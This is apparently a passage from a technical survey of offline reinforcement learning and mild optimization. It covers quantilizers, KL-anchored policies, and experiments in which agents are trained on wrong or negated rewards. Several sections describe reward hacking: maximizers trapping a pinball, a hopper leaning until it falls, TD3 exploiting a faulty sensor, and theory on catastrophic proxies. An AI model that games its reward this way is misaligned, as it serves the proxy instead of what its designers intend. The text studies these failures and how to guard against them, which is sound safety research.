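Better value estimates help only if the policy makes good use of them. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of value learning and policy learning by training value networks and policies on different amounts of data. They combined three ways of learning values with three ways of turning them into a policy, in eight environments and 15,488 runs. The three ways of producing a policy were AWR's weighted imitation, best-of-N sampling, and DDPG+BC. Like TD3+BC, DDPG+BC moves the policy's actions toward higher estimated values but penalizes departures from the data.

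The choice of policy method often mattered more than the choice of value method. DDPG+BC roughly matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings. One reason is that AWR can only average recorded actions, so it stays within their range. It also relies on a few heavily weighted examples, which makes it prone to overfitting.

Best-of-N sampling's scores are more informative about mild optimization than DDPG+BC's, because best-of-N caps the density ratio and DDPG+BC does not. In the four settings with data from exploratory policies, DDPG+BC averaged 154, best-of-N sampling 108 and AWR 86. In the other twelve, the averages were 51, 46 and 46. The tasks use different scales, so these averages are only a rough guide. The cap seems to lower scores only slightly when the reference policy already behaves sensibly, and much more when it is close to random.

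Park and colleagues then asked whether policies go wrong in familiar states or in new ones. They measured how far an agent's actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: the training states, held-out states from the same source, and the states that the agent reached when it acted. When the agent continued training with new experience on six D4RL tasks, its actions in many of them improved only in the states that it reached itself. Accuracy in those states was also the best predictor of its return.

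Broader data help with this problem. When Park and colleagues added noise to the expert that collected the data, performance generally rose, because the wider range of states was worth more than the lost skill. They also tried adjusting each action during deployment,

a ← a + η · ∇Q(s, a),

where η is a small step size and ∇Q is the direction in which the estimated value rises fastest. This single line of code improved scores on many tasks. But it moves the agent away from its reference in the very states where it has the least data, so a mild optimizer could not use it without giving up its guarantee.

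### Longer tasks

The D4RL tasks are fairly short and don't test stitching much. OGBench is a newer benchmark with 85 datasets in eight types of environment, including mazes, robot arms and drawing. The agent has to reach a goal chosen by the experimenter. In some maze datasets each recorded route covers at most four cells, so an agent may have to join up to eight of them. The table gives success rates in percent for the simulated ant. HIQL is a version of IQL that first chooses an intermediate goal and then the actions to reach it.

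| Maze | Recorded routes | Cloning | IQL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Long | 29 | 71 | 96 |
| Medium | Short | 45 | 29 | 94 |
| Large | Long | 24 | 34 | 91 |
| Large | Short | 3 | 7 | 67 |
| Giant | Long | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| Giant | Short | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Offline methods can evidently stitch, but none of the six methods on the benchmark exceeded a 2% success rate in the giant ant maze with short routes. Robot-arm tasks also get harder as they get longer. The best success rate was 68% with one cube, 40% with two, 4% with three and zero with four.

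Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) found in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* that much more data did not fix this problem. They generated up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual number, for four of the hardest OGBench tasks. They also removed other difficulties, such as learning from images and goals outside the data, and checked that data from the same collection program was good enough for versions with fewer objects. None of the four standard methods tested, including cloning and IQL, solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the task with eight cubes. A network with 591 million parameters, about 35 times the size of the original, did not fix the problem either.

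They attribute this to errors that build up over long tasks, and tested the idea on a simulated combination lock. The lock is a row of up to 4,096 states, each with two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Ordinary one-step Q-learning updates each state's value from the next state's, so an error near the goal can pass through thousands of updates on its way to the start. A 64-step version adds up the rewards over 64 recorded steps before using an estimated value, so an error passes through at most 64 updates. Both versions fit their update targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true values, and its performance dropped faster as the lock grew longer.

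Shortening these chains also helped on the real tasks. The most successful approach, SHARSA, trains two policies to imitate the data. One proposes states to aim for several steps ahead, and the other produces actions to reach them. The agent draws N proposals, aims for the one with the highest estimated value, and does no further optimization. Only SHARSA and a variant that also selects among actions made real progress on all four tasks, though no method mastered them all.

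SHARSA uses best-of-N sampling to choose intermediate goals. In any state, it takes an action at most N times as often as its two behavior-cloned policies would if one of the proposed goals were chosen at random. The method that scaled best therefore had a capped density ratio at each step, which is good evidence that value learning, not the anchor, limited the other methods.

Newer work supports this explanation. Multi-step updates credit an action with whatever the recorded behavior earned afterward, including the effects of its mistakes. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) works through a small grid exactly and finds that a penalty on one recorded path lowers the values of nearby cells, so the agent avoids the best first move. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) returns to the combination lock and reports that 64-step updates diverge if the data contain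 any corruption, while one-step updates tolerate corruption but become inaccurate as the lock gets longer. The paper's own method stays accurate with corrupted data and with longer locks.

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, shorten the chains further. They split each recorded route in half repeatedly, learn the values of the shortest pieces first, and combine them by

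V(start, goal) = V(start, midpoint) · V(midpoint, goal).

The value of a route here is γ raised to the number of steps, so multiplying the values of two segments gives the value of the route that joins them. A route of 4,000 steps needs only about 12 levels of combination. This process teaches the agent the lengths of recorded routes, and a separate update then finds shortcuts by joining different routes. On the five hardest long tasks in OGBench, the method raised the best average score from 55 to 64 using the same data.

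Online training can also raise the limit on performance. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) reports success rates of up to 95% with two cubes and 52% with three after its agents trained online. The best offline methods in the original OGBench results reached 40% and 4%. The setups differ, so only the rough size of the gap is meaningful. Online training also has a drawback for a mild optimizer, because the agent must try actions before anyone knows their hidden harms.

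### What the anchor rules out

A cap on the density ratio limits gains in the same way that it limits hidden cost. If returns are never negative and no whole episode is more than t times as likely under the agent as under the reference, the agent's expected return is at most t times the reference's. This follows from the argument behind Taylor's bound. To raise a success rate from 3% to 67%, an agent must make some episodes at least 22 times as likely as they are under the reference. This bound is more useful than the loose KL-based limit that Mao and colleagues cite.

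The OGBench results suggest how large a cap an agent would need to match the best offline method, if the clone is the reference.

| Task | Clone's success | Best method's success | Smallest possible cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, long routes | 24% | 91% | 3.8 |
| One cube | 6% | 68% | 11 |
| Ant, large maze, short routes | 3% | 67% | 22 |
| Humanoid, large maze, long routes | 1% | 49% | 49 |

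A 0.1-quantilizer over whole episodes has a cap of 10, so it could match only the first of these, however accurate its value estimates were. Capping each step instead would leave more room for improvement, but also for disasters, because the caps multiply over an episode.

An agent anchored to human behavior could become much more reliable than people at what they already do fairly often, but it could not regularly achieve what they almost never do. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, might always succeed at a task that people manage 30% of the time, but it will still almost always fail at one they manage one time in a million.

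How much an anchored agent may stitch depends on what its designers use as the reference. In the maze, the route from the start to the goal has an infinite density ratio relative to the recorded episodes, because none followed it. The ratio is 4 relative to the clone, which takes this route a quarter of the time, and 2.5 relative to the recorded moves. The looser definitions permit better performance, but they also permit untried combinations of familiar actions, such as the dangerous mix of two doctors' drugs.

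The available results with human demonstrations show only modest gains. On four tasks with a simulated robot hand, Kumar and colleagues' tuned CQL succeeded 78% of the time with a hammer, against 71% for cloning. It was about equal to cloning with a pen and worse with a door, and neither method ever relocated an object. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the best method scored 128 with the pen, against 100 for cloning, but TD3+BC scored only 10. These demonstrations may contain too few mistakes for an agent to learn which alternatives are bad. Collecting data from less careful people could help, but if those people also define the reference, their mistakes add to the reference's hidden cost.

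## Does anchoring protect against a wrong reward?

Designers who anchor an agent accept a limit on its gains in return for a limit on its losses, which is prediction (b). A full test compares an anchored agent trained on a wrong reward with both its reference policy and an unanchored agent. Carey made both comparisons, but only in three small games. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have covered far more data and methods, but mostly without comparing the anchored agent with an unanchored one.

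### Quantilizers in three games

Carey changed the rewards in three standard tasks so that maximizing them would lead an agent astray.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time upright plus distance | Leaned forward and fell over |
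| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between bumpers |

People played 901 episodes of Mountain Car, 3,835 of the hopper and 380 of pinball as demonstrations. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the top fraction q of these episodes, with q as low as 0.01. An imitator learned from all the episodes, and the maximizers were standard trial-and-error algorithms.

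In all three games, the maximizer earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers earned a higher true reward than it did. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but in the detailed results only one quantilizer, the hopper's with q = 0.01, clearly beat the imitator. The hopper's other quantilizers barely improved on imitation, and those in Mountain Car and pinball did somewhat worse. The anchor limited the losses, but in two of the three games the designer would have done better to ignore the reward and copy people.

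Even the hopper result depended heavily on the choice of proxy. In the human demonstrations, leaning forward correlated with better performance, so the top 1% of episodes by lean were also good episodes by the true reward. The hopper also acted on the average of its networks' predictions instead of sampling, so Taylor's bound did not apply to it.

The theory would have suggested pinball as the best case. Let I be the hidden reward, which is the hidden cost with its sign reversed, and suppose that I never exceeds some limit c. Then c − I is a non-negative cost, and Taylor's argument applies to it. If the reference's average hidden reward is at least −k, a q-quantilizer's is at least

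c − (k + c)/q = −k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

With k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the guarantee is −1 if c is 0, but −10 if c is 1. If c has no limit, there is no guarantee. Pinball is the only one of the three games where c has a limit, because the penalty can only lower the score. Its quantilizers still did worse than imitation, while those in the hopper game, which has no guarantee, did best. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits how far a quantilizer can fall but does not guarantee that it will beat its reference. Carey also points out that the networks learned from only a sample of the reference.

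Carey also covers the reverse case, where hidden losses are at most c but hidden gains have no limit. A maximizer is then guaranteed at least the highest proxy reward minus c, and an imitator at least its average proxy reward minus k. No policy can guarantee more than the larger of these two amounts, so a quantilizer has no worst-case advantage over choosing between maximizing and imitating.

### Sixteen thousand agents with the wrong reward

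In the largest test, Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents (*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward, and scored the resulting policies by the true reward. They did this on 15 D4RL datasets (five grades of data for each of three simulated bodies) and on 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark.

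Their five methods were CQL, IQL, the Decision Transformer, ATAC and PSPI. The last two have been proved pessimistic. Both train a critic to give a low estimate of the policy's value that still fits the data, and train the policy to score well on that estimate. The table gives ATAC's D4RL scores.

| Dataset | Recorded behavior | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
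| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 64.8 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Hopper, expert | 108.5 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walker, random | 0.0 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 14.8 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
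| Walker, medium-expert | 82.7 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| Walker, expert | 107.1 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| Half-cheetah, random | −0.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 27.2 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

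On the medium hopper data, training with each of the three wrong rewards produced better results than training with the true one. The negated reward penalizes the hopper for every step it stays upright and for moving forward, yet the hopper trained with it stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 808 with the true reward and 457 in the recorded episodes.

Wrong rewards did more damage on the medium-replay data, which come from policies throughout a training run. On those data, they lowered ATAC's scores by roughly 20 to 50 points with the hopper and the walker. With the half-cheetah, they removed most of the gain from the true reward, except on the random and expert data, where that gain was small.

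A mild optimizer has to be judged against its reference, which here is the recorded behavior. Even with the worst of the three wrong rewards, ATAC did at least as well as that behavior on 13 of the 15 datasets. The exceptions are the medium-expert data for the walker and the half-cheetah. Li and colleagues count the half-cheetah results as failures because they compare them with training on the true reward, which did much better.

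The other methods differed widely. By the same count, PSPI did as well as the recorded behavior on 10 datasets, while IQL and CQL did so on only four each. The Decision Transformer hardly reacted to the reward. On the medium walker data, it scored 76.6 with the true reward and between 75.5 and 75.8 with the wrong ones. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because it does not explicitly maximize returns. Ignoring the reward protects an agent from a wrong one but also limits how much it can benefit from a correct one.

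These scores also make the methods look somewhat better than they are. For each dataset and reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of every method except the Decision Transformer, mainly to vary the degree of pessimism, and kept the setting that scored best by the true reward. Designers who had only a wrong reward could not choose a setting this way. The choice was also noisy, because each setting was run only twice. With random rewards, PSPI scored 101.1 on the medium-expert hopper data during tuning but 58.8 in the ten final runs.

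### Why staying in the data can be enough

How can an agent learn to hop from a reward that penalizes hopping? Li and colleagues' explanation is that a pessimistic agent has a second objective, which nobody wrote down. Let r̃ be the reward in the dataset, right or wrong, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the data made up of action a in state s. A sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately solves this problem:

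maximize E[Σ γᵗ r̃(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ · 1{μ(sₜ, aₜ) = 0}] ≤ 0.

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the agent does something the data do not contain, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore collects as much reward as it can without leaving the data. Li and colleagues call this a *survival instinct*. Staying within the data requires planning ahead, because an action that appears in the data can still lead to a state where the data contain no further actions.

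As a rough example, suppose the hopper's negated reward is −1 for every step upright and the discount factor is 0.99. Staying up forever is then worth −100. ATAC lets its value estimates fall as low as twice the worst possible return, or −200 here. If the critic assigns a value near −200 to anything outside the data, staying up is the better option, even though the agent loses a point at every step.

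In theory, pessimism also protects fully against a reward that is wrong only outside the data. Li and colleagues consider every reward function that agrees with r̃ on the data and takes values between −R and 1 elsewhere. They call a method *R-admissible* if, given enough data, its policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, whichever of these functions is the true reward. They prove that ATAC, PSPI and several other methods are R-admissible, and that stronger pessimism gives a larger R.

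This protects against hidden costs outside the reference's support. If a proxy is wrong only about actions that the reference never takes, the reference's dataset is the same whether it records proxy or true rewards. Every standard D4RL run therefore also tests the agent on such proxies, although the test is fairly easy because no recorded reward encourages the actions that the proxy gets wrong.

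Inside the support, pessimism alone gives no such protection, and the outcome depends on the data. Li and colleagues say that a dataset has a *positive data bias* if staying within it is enough to do well. Formally, μ is 1/ε-positively biased for a set of rewards if, for every r̃ in the set, any policy that solves the constrained problem to within δ has a true return at most ε + O(δ) below the best possible. A smaller ε means a stronger bias.

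The paper gives two main examples of this bias. The first is data produced entirely by an optimal policy. An agent can stay within such data only by acting optimally, so the bias is infinite. The second is *length bias*, where longer episodes tend to be better. In the medium hopper data, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length, because the hopper keeps earning reward until it falls. Half-cheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so they have no length bias.

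Their main theorem shows that if the method is pessimistic enough and the data have a positive bias for a set of rewards, the agent's true return is close to the best possible for every reward in the set. Offline reinforcement learning is then "doubly robust", since it can succeed if either the reward is right or the data are suitably biased.

To estimate the bias of a dataset, Li and colleagues train a method on all three wrong rewards and compute

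J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0),

where J* is an estimate of the best possible return and the other terms are the true returns of the three policies. If 100 is the best possible score, ATAC's results give about 12 for the medium hopper data, 1.7 for the medium half-cheetah data, and infinity for the expert hopper data. The estimate depends on the method as well as the data, and it can be low for a harmless reason. On the medium half-cheetah data, no wrong reward took ATAC below the recorded behavior. The estimate is low because that behavior is mediocre.

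### A grid with lava

Li and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a small grid in which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. In 400 of the dataset's 500 episodes, the agent touches the lava and the recording stops. In the other 100, it takes the best route to the key and stays there until time runs out.

A clone that copies the most common action in each state walks into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic method for small environments, gets the best possible return, 0.92, with the true reward and with all three wrong ones. It assigns a very low value to any state for which the data contain no action. Every lava episode ends in such a state, but the data include actions at the key until the last step, so only the route to the key avoids the low value.

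With a negated reward, the lava episodes would rank highest. They make up 80% of the data, so a 0.2-quantilizer over whole episodes would touch the lava every time and never find the key. Taylor's bound allows this because the reference is already dangerous. The pessimistic agent does better because the recordings stop at the lava. If they had continued there as long as they did at the key, the agent could have touched the lava without leaving the data, and a negated reward would have favored doing so.

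### How the recordings end

Much therefore depends on how the experimenters treat the end of an episode. Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed every transition in which the hopper or the walker falls. With those transitions left in, an agent could stay within the data by falling. In the example with a reward of −1 per step, an agent loses about one point if it ends the episode with a recorded fall and 100 if it stays up, so the best policy would be to fall at once. They also removed the transitions for a technical reason, which is that D4RL's records of falls do not contain a valid next state.

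Removing the falls from the data gives the agent information about what the designers want. The negated rewards favor falling, but the edited data exclude it. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues also trained agents on the true reward with the falls removed. These are the scores on the medium walker data, where the recorded behavior scores 62.0.

| Method | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero reward, falls removed | Negated reward, falls removed |
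|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
| PSPI | 87.7 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 53.3 |
| CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 14.5 |

For ATAC and PSPI, removing the falls made little difference, so the rest of the drop comes from the wrong reward. CQL collapsed even with the true reward, so its score of 2.0 with zero rewards is poor evidence about wrong rewards. IQL did better with either wrong reward than with the true one after the falls were removed. Li and colleagues suspect that value learning became less stable without any signal that episodes end. They did not train agents on wrong rewards with the falls left in, which would have been a harder test.

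Each Meta-World dataset has 110 episodes, 10 from a script written to solve the task and 100 from the same script with random noise added to its actions. The way an episode ends shows whether the robot succeeded. Li and colleagues changed the tasks so that an episode ends when the robot succeeds, and marked that final state as lasting forever. A failed episode stops after 500 steps without that mark. A pessimistic agent can therefore stay within the data indefinitely only by succeeding.

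This was enough for some tasks. ATAC inserted a peg successfully 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero rewards and 92% with negated rewards, compared with 58% for cloning. But it opened a drawer 72% of the time with the true reward and 35% with zero rewards, compared with 88% for cloning. In the original version of Meta-World, every episode lasts 500 steps whether or not the robot succeeds. Li and colleagues note that data from that version would not generally have a positive bias.

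### Removing unsafe data

Designers could use the same mechanism on purpose by deleting everything harmful from the data and relying on pessimism to keep the agent within what remains. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 datasets from Offline SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated vehicles earn rewards for a task and incur separate costs for unsafe behavior. They removed every transition with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The agents saw the true task reward but no costs, so they had the kind of incomplete objective that mild optimization is meant to handle.

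An agent is safe by the benchmark's standard if its total cost stays below about 34. ATAC met this standard on 9 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 6. Li and colleagues also took the best specialized safety method for each task, and these met it on 7. The specialized methods had access to the cost labels, but a simple filter did about as well.

The result is less reassuring when compared with the theorem. The filtered data contained no costs, so an agent that never left them should have incurred almost none. Yet ATAC incurred about half the permitted cost even in its safest result, and between 2.8 and 6 times that limit on the four tasks that involve driving in circles, so the agents regularly left the data. Li and colleagues think that a safe policy may be hard to learn from the circle data. The theorem also assumes that some policy can stay within the data indefinitely, and deleting the unsafe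 transitions may have left gaps that no policy could avoid.

### When the reward hardly matters

If an agent does equally well with any reward, the reward may be irrelevant on the D4RL datasets, and the results would be little evidence that anchoring protects against a wrong one. Researchers had noticed hints of this insensitivity to reward before Li and colleagues explained it. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that giving zero reward to all unlabeled data often worked well, without any attempt to learn the missing rewards.

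Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) wanted to study how well an agent can learn a reward from human comparisons, so they needed tasks where the reward makes a difference. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, they tested the benchmarks by training AWR, the weighted imitation method, with the true rewards, with zero rewards, and with every reward set to the dataset's average reward. These are some of the returns.

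| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 |
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

With zero rewards, no action has an advantage over any other, so AWR gives every recorded action the same weight and becomes behavior cloning. On the hopper and half-cheetah data, cloning was nearly as good as AWR with the true reward. Shin and colleagues devised a measure of how much of the true reward's performance is lost when training uses uninformative rewards. The loss was a fifth or more on only 5 of the 17 datasets. Those five included both mazes, where the data come from trips to random destinations and only the reward identifies the right destination.

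The average reward beat the zero reward on all five hopper datasets, probably because it carries some information about the task. A constant positive reward rewards the hopper for every step before it falls, and staying upright is a large part of the true objective. The AWR results for the hopper and the half-cheetah do not show what Shin and colleagues also argue, that agents trained on expert data often reach expert performance without a useful reward. On the expert hopper data, AWR returned only 571.7 with the true reward, less than a fifth of the expert's return. Its score with a constant reward was similar, so both policies were about equally poor.

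More recent papers have changed their experiments because of this problem. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) avoids D4RL for its main tests because of the survival instinct, and instead uses exploratory data from another set of simulated bodies. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports IQL's scores with true rewards and with zero rewards on every task, to show how much the reward contributes.

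### When the reward matters a great deal

Shin and colleagues also built tasks in which the learned behavior depends almost entirely on the reward. In one, a cart with a pole attached moves along a track, and the dataset contains 1,000 episodes of random movements. People can specify several different goals for the same data by stating their preferences between short clips. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 200, in which the cart stayed in view and the pole behaved as requested.

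| Goal | Recorded data | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole upright | 23 | 111 |
| Spin it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spin it counterclockwise | 72 | 190 |

All three agents learned from the same recordings and so had the same anchor, yet they behaved in incompatible ways. If the designers wanted a balanced pole but mistakenly rewarded spinning, learning from these recordings would not prevent the spinning. Broad data make an agent more useful when the reward is right, but also more vulnerable to a wrong reward.

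Unintended reward errors can also cause large losses on data like these. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Meta-World datasets from which agents cannot learn the tasks with random or constant rewards. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests IQL on datasets designed to have the same property. With the true rewards, IQL succeeded 65% of the time at closing a box, 85% at sweeping and 65% at hammering. With an ordinary reward model trained on 500 comparisons between clips, the rates fell to 15%, 43% and 6%. Doubling the number of comparisons barely helped. A better method of learning the reward raised hammering to 50%, so most of the loss on that task came from the reward rather than the anchor.

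An offline method that tolerates scattered errors in its data may still follow a reward that is consistently wrong. According to *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025), earlier work found that many leading offline methods fail on corrupted data, while IQL has some inherent robustness. But in Li and colleagues' experiments, IQL was among the methods most easily harmed by a wrong reward.

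### Limited harm or an irrelevant reward?

To tell the two explanations apart, we need a dataset where the true reward clearly helps, a wrong reward clearly hurts, and the reference lies in between. The best example is the medium-expert half-cheetah data. Half of the episodes come from an expert and half from a weaker policy. No episode ends early, so the endings carry no information. These are the scores with the true and the negated reward.

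| Method | True reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 91.5 | 41.0 |
| PSPI | 86.7 | 42.2 |
| IQL | 94.8 | 37.9 |
| CQL | 75.2 | 42.4 |

The recorded behavior scores 64.4 on average, and the medium policy alone scores 40.7. All four methods moved toward the expert with the true reward and ended up close to the medium policy with the negated one. With the negated reward, the agents still ran forward, although they would have earned the most reward by running backward as fast as possible, which the recorded policies did not do. The anchor kept them from running backward, but it let them choose the worse half of the data.

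A 0.5-quantilizer over whole episodes would have behaved similarly, since the negated reward ranks the weaker half of the episodes first. If an episode's hidden loss is how far its score falls below 100, the reference's average loss is 35.6, and Taylor's bound is twice that, or 71.2. Choosing only the weaker half gives an average loss of about 59, which is substantially worse than the reference but within the bound.

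The medium-replay hopper data also support the view that anchoring limits harm, at least for ATAC and PSPI. Negating the reward cut their scores by more than half, but both still did at least twice as well as the recorded behavior. But the experimenters had removed the falls here, which may explain some of the protection. On the expert data and the medium hopper data, the reward made so little difference to ATAC that its scores are hardly a test of prediction (b).

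There are two other reasons for caution. First, zero and random rewards give an agent no incentive to behave in any particular way. A random reward averages 0.5 for every action, so once the noise cancels out, an agent gains nothing by preferring one action to another. Only the negated reward gives it an incentive to behave badly. Second, Li and colleagues did not train an unanchored agent on their wrong rewards, so their results do not measure how much harm the anchors prevented. Carey's results do measure this, but the maximizers and quantilizers used different learning algorithms, so the anchor was not the only difference between them.

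Safety researchers worry more about rewards that fail only for a few unusual actions, as in Carey's pinball game. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built several tasks like this for agents that learn by trial and error. In one, a faulty sensor gives a half-cheetah a bonus when it moves fast with its front end low. Random movements seldom trigger the fault, but TD3, the trial-and-error method on which TD3+BC is based, learned to exploit it.

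Their remedy, which uses no reference policy, has the agent check any transition with an unexpected reward before learning from it. The agent simulates a short period of training with the transition and another without it. It then scores both policies by what it has learned about rewards so far, and discards the transition if learning from it would lower the score. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. For the robots, a starting dataset of random movements was enough. A policy held close to those movements would probably never have triggered the faulty sensor, but it could not have learned to run either. Opryshko and colleagues see the same trade-off in anchors generally.

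## How strong should the anchor be, and how can it be set?

Prediction (c) is that an anchor of intermediate strength does better than either imitation or unrestrained optimization. To benefit from this, designers have to find that strength without being able to measure the true reward.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

The KL-penalized agent chooses actions in proportion to β(a) exp(U(a)/τ). Write k for 1/τ, so that k = 0 gives the reference policy and a larger k means a looser anchor. If T(a) = U(a) − c(a) is the true reward of an action, the agent's expected true reward changes with k at the rate

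dE[T]/dk = Cov(U, T) = Var(U) − Cov(U, c),

where the variance and covariances are those under the agent's current policy. Loosening the anchor helps as long as the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated among the actions the agent now takes. At k = 0 this is the condition that Laidlaw and colleagues use to define a proxy, so any proxy that meets their definition brings some improvement at first, at least when the agent makes a single choice. The true reward stops rising when the covariance between proxy reward and hidden cost grows as large as the variance of the proxy reward. With a perfect proxy this never happens.

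Lowering a quantilizer's q removes the lowest-ranked actions it still takes. This helps if their true reward is below the agent's average. In the example of the hopper's four gaits, the best value is q = 0.4, where the agent has dropped only the shuffle. Its true reward is 1.88, compared with 1.35 for imitation and −96 for the maximizer.

The position of the peak depends on how much hidden cost the reference has. Suppose proxy rewards are normally distributed under the reference, with everything measured in standard deviations. Suppose also that the hidden cost averages 0.01 and comes entirely from the reference's highest-scoring actions, the worst case that Taylor's bound allows.

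| q | Gain in proxy reward | Hidden cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

As q shrinks, the proxy gain grows roughly as √(2 ln(1/q)) while the hidden cost grows as 1/q, so the cost eventually exceeds the gain. If the reference's hidden cost were a hundred times smaller, the best q would be about 0.0004 and the net gain about 3.4. Designers who wrongly assumed this smaller cost would choose q = 0.0004 and have a net loss of about 21. Designers who wrongly assumed the larger cost would choose q = 0.03 and gain 2.3 instead of 3.4. In this case, anchoring too loosely is therefore a much worse error than anchoring too tightly.

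### The far end of the curve

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study what happens as optimization power grows without limit. Their optimizer starts from a distribution that gives every state of the world some probability, and shifts probability toward the states with the highest proxy value as its power k increases. The KL-penalized agent is one such optimizer. They call a proxy *catastrophic* if every such optimizer eventually drives the expected true value to its lowest possible level. They then ask whether a catastrophic proxy could pass any of three kinds of accuracy test.

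- The world has finitely many states with values between 0 and 1, and the test limits the share of states where the proxy and true values differ. If people value the states differently but consider none of them perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass unless the test allows no errors at all.
- The world is a continuous, bounded space. The test limits the probability that the two values differ by more than some tolerance at a randomly sampled point. However strict the test, a catastrophic proxy can pass, because a continuous function can match the true values almost everywhere and have a thin spike at the worst point.
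- The agent values everything that people value, but it may make different trade-offs. A restaurant agent that cares about both meals served and customer satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction entirely. In general, the true value can end up as low as that of the worst state in which nothing people value can increase without something else decreasing.

These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say that the proxy with the spike is not particularly natural, and that estimating the probability of catastrophe would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce. The theorems also apply only in the limit, so they don't imply that the true value rises first.

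One of their examples can show both the rise and the fall. An agent sets two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn and crash. The agent has the same values, except that it puts the crash at 1. Suppose the reference crashes the trains 1% of the time and chooses each of the other three outcomes 33% of the time. The KL-penalized agent then behaves as follows:

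| k | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true value | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

A 0.1-quantilizer crashes the trains 10% of the time and also gets 0.81. Better optimization does not change this while q stays fixed, which is the kind of reason Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers as an alternative to maximizers. But a designer who kept lowering q would cause the same crash.

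### Sweeps in offline reinforcement learning

On D4RL, an intermediate anchor usually beats both extremes. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduces MCQ, a method whose critic minimizes a weighted sum of two errors. The usual error on recorded actions has weight λ. The other error, with weight 1 − λ, keeps the values of the policy's own actions from rising above those of well-supported ones. At λ = 1, the method is ordinary SAC, with no anchor. On the two datasets in the paper's sweep, values of λ from 0.7 to just under 1 generally worked well, and lower values gave significantly lower scores.

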